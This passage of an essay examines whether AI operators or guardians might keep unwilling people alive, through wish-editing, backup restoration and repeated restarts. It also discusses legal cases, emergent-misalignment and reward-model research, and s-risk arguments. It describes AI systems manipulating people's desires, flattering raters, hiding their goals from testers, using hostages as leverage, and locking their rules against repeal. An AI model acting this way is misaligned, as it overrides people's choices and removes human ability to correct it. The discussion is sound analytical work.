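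Their deliberately simple examples show what could go wrong, but not how often it does. They see similar incentives in systems already in use. Companies train many chatbots on ratings that people give after reading an answer. This resembles the first rule, because a chatbot can earn a better rating by flattering the reader as well as by helping. A guardian AI that learned from how satisfied people were afterwards could learn to edit their wishes in the same way, even if it were not hostile and had no rule against letting people die.

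### The case for editing

The best defence of editing is that nobody chooses their first desires. Parents bring up children to enjoy life before the children can agree to it, and a good therapist may help a man to want things he had given up on. Helen did not choose the causes of her wish to die either. After the edit she thinks clearly, enjoys her days and has no complaint, so it is hard to say who the victim is.

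The defence of editing is stronger still if Helen will never be allowed to leave, because she would then spend the next thousand years either longing to go or content, and contentment seems kinder. But she has only those two options because the operator refuses to release her. The operator could still let her go, so editing her wish away isn't merciful, as it could be if done by someone who had no power to release her.

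Upbringing and therapy show that shaping a desire is not always wrong, but they differ from Helen's edit in ways that suggest three limits.

*Prior consent.* Unlike a small child, Helen has a settled view to override, and unlike most therapists' patients, she has not asked for help. If she asked for an edit because she was tired of wanting to die and wished she could enjoy life again, making it would respect her authority over her own life. Asking first is practical even when people are in great distress. Everyone in the French ketamine trial was suicidal, and all of them gave written consent. But the consent has to be to a particular change, because agreeing in advance to the removal of any future wish to die would raise the same problems as Helen's 200-year contract. Consent also means little if the only alternative offered is endless despair. The man with Parkinson's disease also had two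 bad options, but his doctors had not withheld a better one.

Brain stimulation is relatively easy to reverse. Meier and D'Sa note that its effects usually fade within hours of switching it off, whereas drugs can take weeks to leave the body and the effects of psychiatric surgery are mostly permanent. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes an exception, in which mania continued after the current had stopped.

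Making the edit reversible does little to protect Helen, because once edited she won't ask to reverse it. Leentjens and colleagues observe that patients can stop taking a drug on their own but largely depend on a doctor to adjust a stimulator. The edit would therefore have to end automatically, say after a month. Helen would then have her old desires back and remember both states when she decided whether to renew it, so her approval would be informative again. If 80% of people for whom the edit was right approved at that point, and 20% of those for whom it was wrong, the likelihood ratio would be 4, and Helen's approval would raise a 30% estimate that the edit was right for her to about 63%. This trial should come at the start, because bringing back her wish to die after fifty happy years would itself seriously harm her, and she would have good reason to refuse.

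One limit is that a person's wish to die should be changed only through reasons. If a friend persuades Helen that there is something she would still love to do, her wish changes because she has learned something, and she was free to disagree. Ketamine, like editing, does not work through reasons, so this limit cannot apply to every treatment. It applies only when the person's judgement is sound, because someone who can weigh reasons should get the chance to.

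A superintelligence might only appear to satisfy this limit. If it could persuade anyone to stay alive, whether or not they had good reason to, its arguments would amount to editing their wishes through conversation. Real persuasion has to be able to fail, and should fail more often when the reasons are bad. An operator could show that it met this standard by pointing to people who had listened to the arguments, still wanted to die, and been free to do so.

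## Does restoring a backup override a decision to end one's life?

An operator that holds backups can let people end their lives and then restart them from a state saved before they wanted to die, so it does not need to persuade them to live or edit their wish to die.

Suppose Ana is an upload whose operator saves a backup of her in January. During the spring she decides to end her life, and the friends and doctors she talks to find her healthy and clear-headed. In June she asks the operator to stop running her, and it does. In July it starts running the January backup. The woman who wakes up thinks it is still January. She has never asked to die, and she is glad to be alive.

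We can call these two women June Ana and July Ana without assuming that they are different people. Clara, who refused revival and was revived anyway, would wake up remembering her refusal. July Ana has no such memory, so she cannot object on June Ana's behalf unless somebody tells her what happened.

### Whether Ana's exit succeeded

Parfit held that psychological continuity, which he called Relation R, is what matters in survival. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) describes his psychological spectrum, in which one person's memories are gradually replaced with another's. Parfit concluded that there may be no answer to whether someone in the middle of the spectrum is still the original person.

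Varying the age of Ana's backup produces a similar spectrum. If the backup were a minute old, she would wake up still wanting to die, and restoring her would amount to refusing her request. If it were a hundred years old, July Ana might be almost a stranger to June Ana. A five-month-old backup is much closer to the first case. If Ana is 200, she has lost the memory of about 0.2% of her life, though that part includes her decision and her reasons for it. This resembles amnesia, which people survive. On this account, her attempt to die mostly failed, and the operator wronged June Ana by bringing back nearly all of her after she asked to die.

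Other philosophers think a person continues only as long as a particular body or process does. An upload has no ordinary body, so the running program would have to continue. June Ana's program ended in June and did not resume from where it stopped. On this view, her exit succeeded, and July Ana is a new person with Ana's memories. The operator may still have wronged June Ana by using her data against her wishes, but it has not made her live. It could also wrong July Ana by giving her a bad life.

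Wiley and Koene challenge a popular view of this kind, which holds that replacing a brain's neurons one by one with artificial ones would preserve the person, while scanning the brain and building a copy would create somebody else. They compare both procedures with replacing every neuron at once. Copying differs from all-at-once replacement mainly in where the new brain is, and gradual replacement differs in how long it takes. They think neither difference can determine whether the person survives, so either both procedures preserve the person or neither does. They set aside cases in which the original carries on alongside a copy. Ana's case has a similar complication, because the January state has led to two different lives.

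On a third account, a person can branch. Wiley has defended this idea elsewhere, as has Michael Cerullo. January Ana has two continuations, and both are Ana. One ended in June and the other began in July. June Ana succeeded in ending her own branch, but Ana still exists. Whether the operator wronged June Ana depends on whether she had the authority to decide what happened to the January backup as well as to herself.

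| Account of identity | Did the exit succeed? | Who may have been wronged |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Mostly not | June Ana, because most of her is alive again |
| Continuity of body or process | Yes | June Ana, through the use of her data, and July Ana, if her life is bad |
| Branching | Only for the June branch | June Ana, if the January state was hers to decide about |

### What July Ana could say for restoring her

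July Ana could say that she has refused nothing and that she likes her life, which she would never have had if the operator had obeyed June Ana completely. No one is forcing her to stay alive, as long as she can end her life if she later wants to.

She could add that June Ana had no right to decide for her. Suppose the operator had run two Anas side by side since January, and one of them asked to die. Nobody would think the request allowed the operator to delete the other. June Ana's decision may also have come from events that July Ana need not live through in the same way, such as a friendship that ended badly in March.

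This case is strongest if July Ana is a new person, because then nobody who chose to die has been brought back. It is also fairly strong on the branching account. If Ana is one person who has lost five months of memories, July Ana's gladness matters less, because the same person chose to die when she knew more.

### What June Ana could say against it

Only one Ana was running in June. The January state was a stored file that could not want anything, and June Ana was the only person who could decide what should happen to it. The case of two Anas running side by side is different because each already has her own life to lose.

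June Ana also knew everything that January Ana knew and had lived five months longer. She could remember being content in January, and she still decided to end her life. Her decision was about whether Ana should go on living at all, and July Ana exists only because the operator ignored it.

Ana agreed to the backup, as the operator might point out, but she probably wanted it in case of an accident. Someone who insures her house against fire has not agreed to let the insurer rebuild it after she chooses to demolish it.

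Like Helen's approval after an edit, July Ana's gladness is weak evidence about June Ana's decision, because an accurate copy of January Ana would wake up glad whether that decision was wise or foolish. The operator could learn more by showing July Ana a recording of June Ana's reasons, then giving her time to think and the ability to end her life if she chose. If she still wanted to live after that, her answer would deserve more weight.

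The backup also changes the argument about irreversible mistakes. A guardian AI could defend refusing a request to die by arguing that nobody can correct a mistaken death. But once a backup exists, the same caution favours leaving it switched off. If the operator doesn't restore Ana from the January backup now, it can still do so next year, but once it has restored her, it cannot undo this without ending the life of a woman who wants to live.

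However, Ana's exit would not be complete while the file existed, and deleting it is irreversible too. An unsure operator could keep the file for a fixed period without running it, then delete it. This would be a much smaller imposition than keeping June Ana awake for the same period, because nobody would have to live through the wait.

### Restarting until one of them stays

If July Ana also decides to end her life, the operator can start the January state again and get another woman who has never refused. It can repeat this as often as it likes.

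If each restored Ana independently has a 90% chance of choosing to end her life, the chance that at least one of the first *n* chooses to live is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That chance passes 50% at the seventh restoration and 90% at the 22nd. On average, it takes ten restorations to get an Ana who chooses to live, after nine who end their lives. If each Ana takes five months to decide, ten restorations would take just over four years, or less than four hours at the speed of Story's virtual world.

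The operator can then introduce visitors to a contented woman who truthfully says she is grateful for her life, but the operator found her by selection.

Suppose a visitor thinks it equally likely that restoring Ana suits her, in which case 90% of restored Anas would stay, or that it doesn't, in which case only 10% would. If the visitor knows that the operator restored Ana once and she stayed, the probability that restoration suits her rises to 90%. If the operator may have restored her as many as 22 times and the visitor knows only that one Ana stayed, the probability rises to just 53%, because the operator would probably have found one willing to stay either way. The visitor therefore needs a record of every run, including those that ended.

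The calculation assumes that the choices are independent, but they might not be. All the Anas start from the same state, and if the computer gave each the same experiences, they might all make the same choice, in which case restarting would achieve nothing. But the operator could change the conditions each time, perhaps by hiding bad news or introducing a charming neighbour, until Ana chose to stay. A capable AI might need far fewer than ten attempts, and the method would begin to resemble editing her wishes.

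*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that repeatedly rolls back a brain emulation called Emma to earlier states in which she works better. For office work, the company finds that she is most productive when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday. The company wants a useful worker, while someone who restores a backup to override a decision to die wants a person who is willing to live, but both pick the version of a person that suits their purpose.

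Bradley and Saad doubt that keeping backups would make it ethical to destroy unwanted versions of Emma. At best, they think, backups would reduce wrongful destruction by causing more wrongful creation. They also argue that benefits to one individual cannot make up for wrongs to another, just as a thief cannot repair a theft by giving a present to a stranger. If the ten Anas are different people, the tenth woman's happiness does nothing for the nine who wanted to leave. If they are the same person, she has refused nine times and agreed once, and the operator has acted only on the agreement.

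A single restart would be easier to defend if Ana had asked for one as a second opinion. She could arrange for July Ana to hear her reasons and decide again, on condition that the operator restored no more copies of her after that.

### Patients revived against their wishes

No court has ruled on a restored upload. The closest cases concern patients whom doctors or nurses kept alive despite a recorded refusal of treatment. One of the best known is the Ohio Supreme Court's *Anderson v. St. Francis-St. George Hospital, Inc.* (1996).

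Edward Winter, 82, entered an Ohio hospital in May 1988 with chest pains. His wife had deteriorated badly after an emergency resuscitation, and he feared the same would happen to him, so his doctor recorded that staff should not resuscitate him. Three days later his heart went into a dangerous rhythm, and a nurse revived him with an electric shock. The Ohio Supreme Court noted that when he regained consciousness, he thanked her for saving his life. Two days after that, a stroke paralysed his right side. He sued the hospital and remained partly paralysed until his death in 1990, though he enjoyed visits and outings with his family.

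Winter's thanks resemble July Ana's gladness, but he could remember his refusal and came to think the hospital should have obeyed it. July Ana might never learn that she had anything to sue about.

The court accepted that medical staff must obey a patient's refusal of treatment and that interfering with a person's right to die breaches this duty, but it ruled for the hospital by four votes to three. The main opinion declined to treat continued life as an injury, because courts cannot put a price on the difference between existing and not existing. Winter could recover only for harm the unwanted shock directly caused, such as burns or broken bones, and it had caused none. For a physically harmless battery (an unconsented touching), a patient could get only nominal damages, which his estate was not seeking. The estate had wanted $100,000 in medical expenses, according to The Spokesman-Review's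 *Man's Family Loses 'Wrongful Life' Suit*.

The estate also argued that the hospital should pay for Winter's stroke, which he would not have had if the nurse had let him die. The court held that prolonging his life was not the same as causing everything that later happened to him. The dissenting judges would have let the estate try to prove that ignoring his instructions had made a stroke more likely. Pollack, Steinmetz and Lens (1997), in *Anderson v. St. Francis-St. George Hospital*, object that the court recognised a right but provided no remedy.

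Ana would probably do no better than Winter under this reasoning. If July Ana is the same person as June Ana, her complaint, like Winter's, is that her life was prolonged. If she is a new person, her complaint is closer to a "wrongful life" claim, in which a child argues that it would have been better not to be born. The Ohio court rejected such a claim in *Hester v. Dwivedi* (2000). It later explained in *Schirmer v. Mt. Auburn Obstetrics and Gynecologic Associates, Inc.* that it had again declined to compare being with non-being. So whether she is the same person might affect which kind of claim Ana has without helping her win.

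The Georgia Supreme Court took refusals more seriously in its 2016 decision in *Doctors Hospital of Augusta et al. v. Alicea, Administratrix*, although it decided a narrower question. The case concerned Bucilla Stephenson, who was 91 and had said she did not want to depend on a machine to live. Her granddaughter Jacqueline Alicea, who could legally make medical decisions for her, told the hospital to call before putting her on a ventilator. Early one morning a surgeon ordered the ventilator without calling. He later explained that the family could always have the tube removed, whereas "we can't undo death". Alicea agreed to more procedures and finally to the removal of the ventilator, and Stephenson died ten days after the surgeon's order.

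The surgeon and the hospital claimed immunity under Georgia's law on advance directives. The court let the case continue. It held that the law protects staff who rely in good faith on the decision of a patient's agent, and there was ample evidence that the surgeon had made the decision himself. The court did not decide whether he or the hospital was liable, or whether anyone could claim damages for continued life.

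The court also recognised that letting a relative's life end can feel very different from having to order the removal of a machine. An operator that told July Ana she could always end her life again would make a mistake similar to the surgeon's. She would have to repeat a decision that June Ana had already made, and she would now be giving up a life she liked.

Since then, some patients' families have had more success in court. In Montana, staff resuscitated Rodney Knoepfle in March 2016 despite his recorded refusal, and intervened again the next day after confirming the refusal, according to the Flathead Beacon. He lived two more years in declining health, according to the Professional Negligence Law Reporter. A jury awarded $209,000 for his medical costs and $200,000 for his pain and suffering. The medical blogger Skeptical Scalpel dates the trial to 2019 and cites a newspaper report that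 this was apparently the first American jury verdict for a plaintiff in such a case.

A New York family also won a jury verdict after clinicians resuscitated Donald Tuohey against his recorded orders, but the Appellate Division, Fourth Department overturned it in *Cianci v University of Rochester* (2025). Medical Futility Blog's *Failing to Follow POLST Is Medical Malpractice* (2025) explains that the family lost because its experts had not given evidence about the standard of care. The court still accepted that a family can sue for malpractice when staff ignore such orders, even in an emergency. In March 2026 it refused to rehear the case or allow a further appeal. Swidler and Bomba, in *MOLST and the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, conclude that following these orders is the standard of care except in exceptional circumstances.

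In *Malpractice Lawsuits Allege Wrongful Prolongation of Life*, Kusterbeck quotes a lawyer who sees growing recognition that ignoring a refusal can do harm. But the Montana jury awarded money for medical bills and suffering, and a healthy July Ana might have neither. Damages are also a poor remedy for June Ana, who wanted nobody to start the backup. A court order forbidding that would suit her better, if someone could ask for it after her death.

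### Rollback in laws written by AI

Human law barely covers returning a person to an earlier state, but AI models have drafted some rules for AI agents. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) ran 40 sessions in which a language model wrote a constitution for an imaginary nation of AI agents. Each session used one of six models. That model played every character in a debate between people with different political outlooks, as well as the secretary who drafted the constitution.

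Thirteen of the 627 clauses in the 40 constitutions dealt with rollback. They came from 11 sessions, and several gave agents a right to return to an earlier state. One constitution forbade resetting an agent without its consent except as a last resort. No clause addressed whether consent given before a rollback still binds the agent that exists afterwards. Ricaud and Galushko point out that the ordinary law of consent assumes that the person who agrees to something will still exist after it happens.

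The models had little room for such details because the secretary had to fit each constitution into two to four short articles. Some, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small, were also not their makers' most capable models. The omission therefore does not show that an AI would miss the problem if asked directly about rollback.

The ban on forced resets might not protect Ana. The operator could say that it had not reset anyone, because it stopped June Ana at her own request and no version of her was running when it started her January backup.

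It is harder to tell whether earlier consent still binds for some agreements than for others. If June Ana promised that any restored Ana would work for the operator, July Ana would owe work she had never agreed to do. A refusal to be restored imposes no duty on July Ana. It binds the operator, much as a will binds its executors, so it can remain valid even if July Ana would be a different person from June Ana.

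A right to return to an earlier state could also make June Ana's wishes clearer. Before stopping her, the operator would have to ask whether she would rather go back to January. Some people might accept, perhaps because grief had worn them out and they thought an earlier self could make a better life. If June Ana declined, the operator could not claim that her decision covered only the last five months. If the operator never asked and she never mentioned the backup, it would have to guess what she wanted, as it would with someone who died without leaving instructions.

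## Would any controller keep unwilling people in existence?

An operator that keeps restarting Ana until one version of her agrees to stay must have a reason to want her there. A company, a guardian AI or a cruel ruler might have one. But many people who fear misaligned AI expect it to have no use for humans and to kill them rather than keep them.

### Why an indifferent AI would keep nobody

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets out an argument that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme by an AI, would end in human extinction. People cannot define ideas such as "happiness" or "being alive" precisely enough for a machine, so the AI's goal will differ from what they meant. The AI can take almost anything apart for resources, including what people need to survive. People would object, which would give the AI a reason to kill them first. Restrictions on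 a powerful enough AI would fail, because it could work through people, build successors or disable the restrictions. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the argument is right, and they suspect that current science may be unable to test it.

If the following argument is right, compulsory existence is a minor worry. Killing someone takes effort once, while confining them takes energy and supervision for as long as the confinement lasts. If an AI in control needed workers or experimental subjects, it could design new minds better suited to the purpose than human ones. It would keep particular people only if its goals involved people, and giving an AI such goals already requires some success at alignment.

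Keeping everyone alive would take little energy for an AI that could use most of the Sun's output. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 billion watts, or roughly two quadrillionths of that output. Growing food would take much more, but still a very small share. Uploads might need even less energy than bodies, and they could not fight back. The energy required would therefore deter an AI that had no reason to keep people, but perhaps not one that had even a weak reason.

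### Taking "prevent deaths" literally

Suppose a government tells a superintelligent AI to minimise human deaths. The instruction would trap people in existence only if the AI took it literally, nobody could correct the AI, keeping people alive was the best way to reduce the number of deaths, and the AI kept them conscious.

An AI trying to minimise the total number of deaths might kill people rather than keep them alive, depending on whether it could cure ageing. If it could not, everyone alive would die eventually, and so would their descendants, so killing all eight billion people at once would cause fewer deaths than leaving them to have children. If it could cure ageing, it would have more reason to keep everyone alive, though it might also forbid births, since someone who is never born cannot die.

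The least plausible part of this scenario is that the AI would keep people awake. A sleeping or frozen person has fewer accidents and needs less looking after. Freezing everyone would still be compulsory existence for those who wanted to die, but they would not suffer. People would be trapped while conscious only if somebody wrote an instruction that ruled out freezing but failed to allow for people who might want to die.

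### Near misses

Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, so most failures of alignment would not produce an AI with the goal of making people suffer. In a near miss, however, the developers have taught the AI that suffering matters, and a small error could make it increase suffering instead of reducing it.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, gives two examples. In one, a cosmic ray reverses the sign of a perfect description of human values, the kind of error Yudkowsky wants AI designs to stay far from. In the other, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it creates enormous numbers of beings with severe mental illness. Tomasik expects far less suffering per unit of resources in the second case, because the suffering is only a side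 effect.

He draws the risk of a near miss as a curve. The risk would be close to zero if nobody did any alignment research, because the AI's goals would have nothing to do with human values, and zero if the research succeeded completely. It peaks somewhere in between, when alignment partly works. More research therefore reduces this risk only if the world is already past the peak, and nobody knows whether it is.

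Tomasik also offers a rough calculation. Suppose the maximum physically possible suffering is M, and the future will by default contain one-millionth of it. An AI that abolished all suffering would prevent 0.000001M. If teaching an AI to oppose suffering creates a probability p that its goal gets reversed and it maximizes suffering instead, the expected extra suffering is about p × M. The teaching does more harm than good when p is above one in a million. This threshold depends entirely on the assumption about the default future, so if the future would otherwise contain a thousandth of M, the threshold would be one in a thousand.

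He calls the calculation simplistic and is unsure what follows from it. He thinks it is probably good for more people to care about suffering and study these problems, but he is less sure about writing that concern into an AI. He is also unsure whether near misses are worse overall than complete failures. An AI with nearly human values might still avoid creating the worst agony, while an indifferent one would have no objection to simulating minds in pain whenever this was useful. Engineers could also guard against a reversed sign by using error-correcting memory and having separate teams specify the goal.

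For a near miss to trap people who are alive now, the developers must almost succeed, the remaining error must concern suffering or consent, testing must fail to catch it, and the AI must apply its values to existing people as well as new ones. If the error is a reversed sign, the least likely of these conditions is that testing fails to catch it, because the AI would behave appallingly as soon as anyone ran it, unless it could hide its goals. A missing value would be easier to overlook. An AI that cared about health, happiness and long life but not about consent could pass nearly every test, because few testers would think to include the case of a healthy person who had wanted to die for twenty years.

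### What errors in training have shown

Something like a reversed sign has already happened on a small scale. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers used people's ratings to train a language model on tasks such as continuing stories in a positive and happy way. Because of a bug, the model learned to produce the text that people would rate worst. The researchers called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

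So an ordinary programming mistake can produce a fluent system that aims at the opposite of what its makers wanted. But this bug reversed one narrow score, and the model could only write text. Its makers could fix the bug and retrain the model, which might not be possible with a superintelligence.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained models to write insecure code without saying that it was insecure. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misaligned behaviour in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared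 when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. One explanation is that a model learns from its training data what kind of author to imitate.

A later experiment comes closer to a sign error. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) studied reward models, which score other models' answers during training. They trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance, deliberately labelling the harmful answer in each pair as the better one. Before this training, one of the models never scored the harmful answer higher in the main test. Afterwards it scored the harmful answer higher in 86% to 97% of pairs on the seven subjects it had not trained on. A version trained to favour politer medical answers scored the harmful answer higher only about 10% of the time.

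The reversal was much less complete on broad, open-ended questions, where the two altered versions preferred the harmful answer in 17% and 37% of pairs. On a question about what the AI would do as ruler of the world, the figures were 1% and 18%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the misalignment as broad but uneven. These models have picked up a tendency to favour harm, but their values are far from the exact opposite of human values.

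Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on superficial features of the training data, such as the length of the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that a single rate of misalignment doesn't show what kind of failure occurred, and that the rate changes with the judge and the threshold. Developers may be able to prevent the effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking one set of internal features throughout training cut one model's rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

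Keeping someone in existence for centuries would take a steady purpose, which a failing AI system may not have. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, describes a paper in which Anthropic researchers argue that the most advanced systems will fail unpredictably rather than by coherently pursuing the wrong goal. Kinne thinks this claim needs closer scrutiny before governments rely on it.

These experiments make it more plausible that a small training mistake could make an AI harmful. They don't show whether such an AI would keep people alive, because none of the models could control whether anyone lived.

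### Cruelty and revenge

The argument from indifference does not apply to an AI that obeyed a cruel person perfectly, because it would act on that person's goals. Better alignment could make this danger worse. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes malevolence in terms of the overlapping traits of manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, and argues that people with these traits often gain power, partly because they are so eager for it. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler ordered a film of the slow executions of men who had plotted to kill him in 1944, and Albert Speer recalled that Hitler had it shown again and again.

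Neither Hitler nor Stalin could have kept his victims alive indefinitely. Althaus and Baumann imagine either dictator with an obedient AI and mind uploading, which could make him immortal and his rule permanent. He could use the same technology to keep his prisoners alive.

To keep unwilling people in existence out of cruelty, someone must win power, control an AI that obeys nobody else, want particular people to suffer for longer than a natural lifetime, and stay in control for that long. Exclusive control of the AI is probably the least likely of these conditions, because rival states, companies and officials would all try to prevent it. Anyone who achieved it would be hard to remove, since they would no longer depend on soldiers and guards who might refuse orders.

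Althaus and Baumann admit that the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers such as war and totalitarianism is "fairly weak". They also suggest that historians may be quicker to notice cruel traits in leaders who did great harm.

A controller might keep unwilling people alive to punish them, without being a sadist. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that people commonly think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. A democracy might sentence a mass murderer to a thousand years in prison and forbid him to die before the sentence ends. Prisons already try to prevent suicide, so only the medicine that kept him alive would be new. This would require neither a dictator nor a superintelligence, but voters would have to keep supporting the sentence for centuries.

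### Hostages, workers and research subjects

A controller might also keep people because they were useful. How useful they would be, and for how long, depends on the purpose.

| Purpose | Reason to stop people from dying | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Hostages | A dead hostage is worthless in a negotiation | Both sides have good reason to reach a deal |
| Labour | Restarting a trained worker is cheaper than training another | AI would probably do the work better |
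| Research | People from the past are rare evidence about it | Records or short simulations might be enough |

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AIs with conflicting goals might cause suffering as a bargaining tactic even if none of them wanted it for its own sake. Suppose one AI cares about people and a rival wants its resources. The rival could capture some people and threaten to hurt them until the first AI gave in. Newly created minds would be less useful as hostages if the first AI cared most about the people it already knew. The better the first AI's values were, the more leverage the hostages would give its rival. But carrying out the threat would leave both AIs worse off than a deal, so very capable AIs would usually try to avoid it. The hostages would remain trapped only if negotiations failed or dragged on.

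Human uploads would be valuable workers only while computers could run a human mind but AI could not match one. AI may well match human minds before computers can run them, so that period might never come. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a future in which trillions of artificial minds do forced computational work, but these would be new minds rather than human uploads.

The researchers in Story's example keep revived people because they know about the past. This reason should weaken with time, since the questioning would eventually end, but experiments could last longer. Someone who wanted to know how a person would react to different events could restart that person from the same backup thousands of times and stop each run after an hour. No copy would live long enough to find existence tedious, but the person could never refuse the next run.

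### A rule that nobody can repeal

Suppose a government requires an AI to prevent every suicide it can. At first, nearly everyone the rule affects is in a crisis, and the rule saves many lives. The government makes the rule very hard to change, so that no hacker or future dictator can switch it off. Two centuries later, people no longer die of old age, and the AI still applies the rule to healthy people who have wanted to die for decades.

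Nobody in this story is cruel, and the AI has not misunderstood its instructions. The government might simply have found the case for a guardian AI convincing. The least plausible part is permanence, because a legislature can usually amend a law once its effects become unpopular, but an AI could take that ability away. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that an AI judges every plan by its current goals, so it will tend to make sure later versions of itself keep those goals. If the first AI powerful enough to resist interference had this rule, its makers' mistake could last as long as the AI did.

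jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) give a similar warning in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, a post about their paper. They say that aligning AI with society's current values would risk "preserving and amplifying our present moral blind spots". They are mostly concerned with suffering that society tolerates, such as factory farming, but a society could also entrench a sensible rule that it had never needed to limit.

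### How likely any of this is

There appears to be no published estimate of the chance that people will end up in compulsory existence. The nearest figures are for other outcomes. AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and half of those who replied said 5% or more. Disempowerment could include being unable to die, but it could also mean a comfortable life under machines that let people die whenever they chose. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions assumed a pessimistic point of view.

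These numbers are only opinions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to calculate the odds that AI will wipe out humanity, and calls the figures that insiders quote best guesses. Researchers have even less evidence for estimating the odds of outcomes that require a powerful AI to keep people alive.

People who study s-risks have compared their likelihood with that of extinction, but without giving numbers. The Center on Long-Term Risk says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, partly because few intelligent agents would have reason to increase suffering. In Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, Sotala says some people at the Foundational Research Institute, which studied these risks, thought extreme suffering might be more probable than extinction. He adds that this depends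 on many assumptions. Both comparisons are about s-risks, so neither estimates the chance that a person alive today will be trapped. Tomasik's one in a million is a break-even point, so it doesn't estimate that chance either.

Breaking a route into steps shows how much depends on guesswork. If a route has four steps and each has a one in four chance, given the steps before it, the whole route has a chance of about 0.4%. At one in five, the chance is 0.16%, and at one in ten it is 0.01%. When Bostrom's simplest model included a 500,000-year trap, building superintelligence stopped being worthwhile once the chance of the trap passed about 0.27%. Nobody can defend a guess of one in five over one in four, but raising each step from the first to the second would be enough to make building superintelligence no longer worthwhile in that model.

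The most believable routes to compulsory existence are probably not the worst. A protective rule requires the fewest unlikely events, and the AI enforcing it would probably treat people's pain and try to keep them comfortable. A reversed sign in an AI's objective would lead to the worst outcome, but it requires an error that engineers know about and can check for. Even under a protective rule, a life that someone has wanted to leave for centuries could be very bad.

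### Whether AI governance neglects suffering

Several recent writers think that governments and AI companies pay too little attention to outcomes like these. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* argues that current work covers security, jobs, democracy and extinction but gives comparatively little attention to suffering. It proposes checking whether existing policies would also reduce suffering and changing those that would not. Grey and Segerie's textbook chapter is consistent with that complaint, since it covers AI risks from biological weapons to mass unemployment at length but discusses s-risks only in a short note marked as optional.

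*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* lists ways AI could cause suffering, including governments that use it for repression, AIs that exploit people as resources, and AIs that hurt people to deter or punish them. No entry is specifically about people whom an AI prevents from dying. So even writers who think suffering is neglected have given this possibility little separate attention.

Giving compulsory existence low priority does not necessarily mean neglecting it. If an indifferent AI is much more likely to kill people than to keep them in existence, a government with limited time has reason to work on extinction first. Many measures would help with both dangers, such as testing AI systems carefully and preventing any one person from controlling them. The Center for Reducing Suffering accepts that its proposals overlap with ordinary AI governance.

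Concerns about extinction and compulsory existence can still lead people to different conclusions. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, a forum post, imagines ageing leaders who want AI quickly because it might let them live for ever, and argues that the possibility of inescapable suffering could persuade them to slow down. Someone worried only about extinction might welcome an AI with an unbreakable rule to keep people alive, while someone worried about compulsory existence would want to know who could change the rule.

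## Has fiction distorted the estimate of the danger?

Novelists and screenwriters imagined people who could not die long before anyone asked how likely that was. No estimate of the danger has been published, so people may judge it by how easily they can picture it, and fiction has made it easy to picture. The stories could make the danger seem greater than it is. They could also lead people to expect the wrong cause, such as a machine that hates them, when a well-meant rule might be more likely to keep them alive against their will.

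### Protective machines

In *With Folded Hands*, Jack Williamson (1947) imagines robots called humanoids that exist "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm". They take over all work and, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new. People cannot choose to die because the humanoids watch them constantly, stop any risky act, and operate on the brains of those who resist. The operation removes even the memory of having rebelled, according to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*. The plot does not depend on people living longer than they do now.

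Stanisław Lem's novel *Observation on the Spot* (1982) is set partly in Luzania, a country on another planet that has filled its surroundings with microscopic machines. This "ethicsphere" is supposed to make breaking an ethical rule as impossible as breaking a law of physics. In one scene, an official invites the visiting narrator to slap him. The narrator tries, but his sleeve stiffens like a metal pipe. When he takes off his jacket and shirt and tries again, his feet slide apart and he falls over. The machines detect the intention to attack from changes in his body, such as a rise in adrenaline.

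Kobiela (2022), in *Betryzacja i etykosfera*, points out that the ethicsphere enforces two separate rules: people may not attack others, and they may not endanger themselves. Enforcing only the first rule would stop murders and still leave people free to die. The ethicsphere's machines also prevent disease and, in the extreme, could give residents a kind of immortality. Even in Lem's version, though, Luzanians can escape the machines by travelling to a neighbouring country that has none.

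In the novel, a computer simulating the philosopher Bertrand Russell compares the ethicsphere to a huge number of invisible straitjackets. Kobiela replies that a prison takes away people's freedom, while the ethicsphere only makes bad acts fail. This is a fair answer to a would-be attacker but a poor one to a woman who wants to end her own life, because she is not trying to wrong anybody and is confined by the failure of her act.

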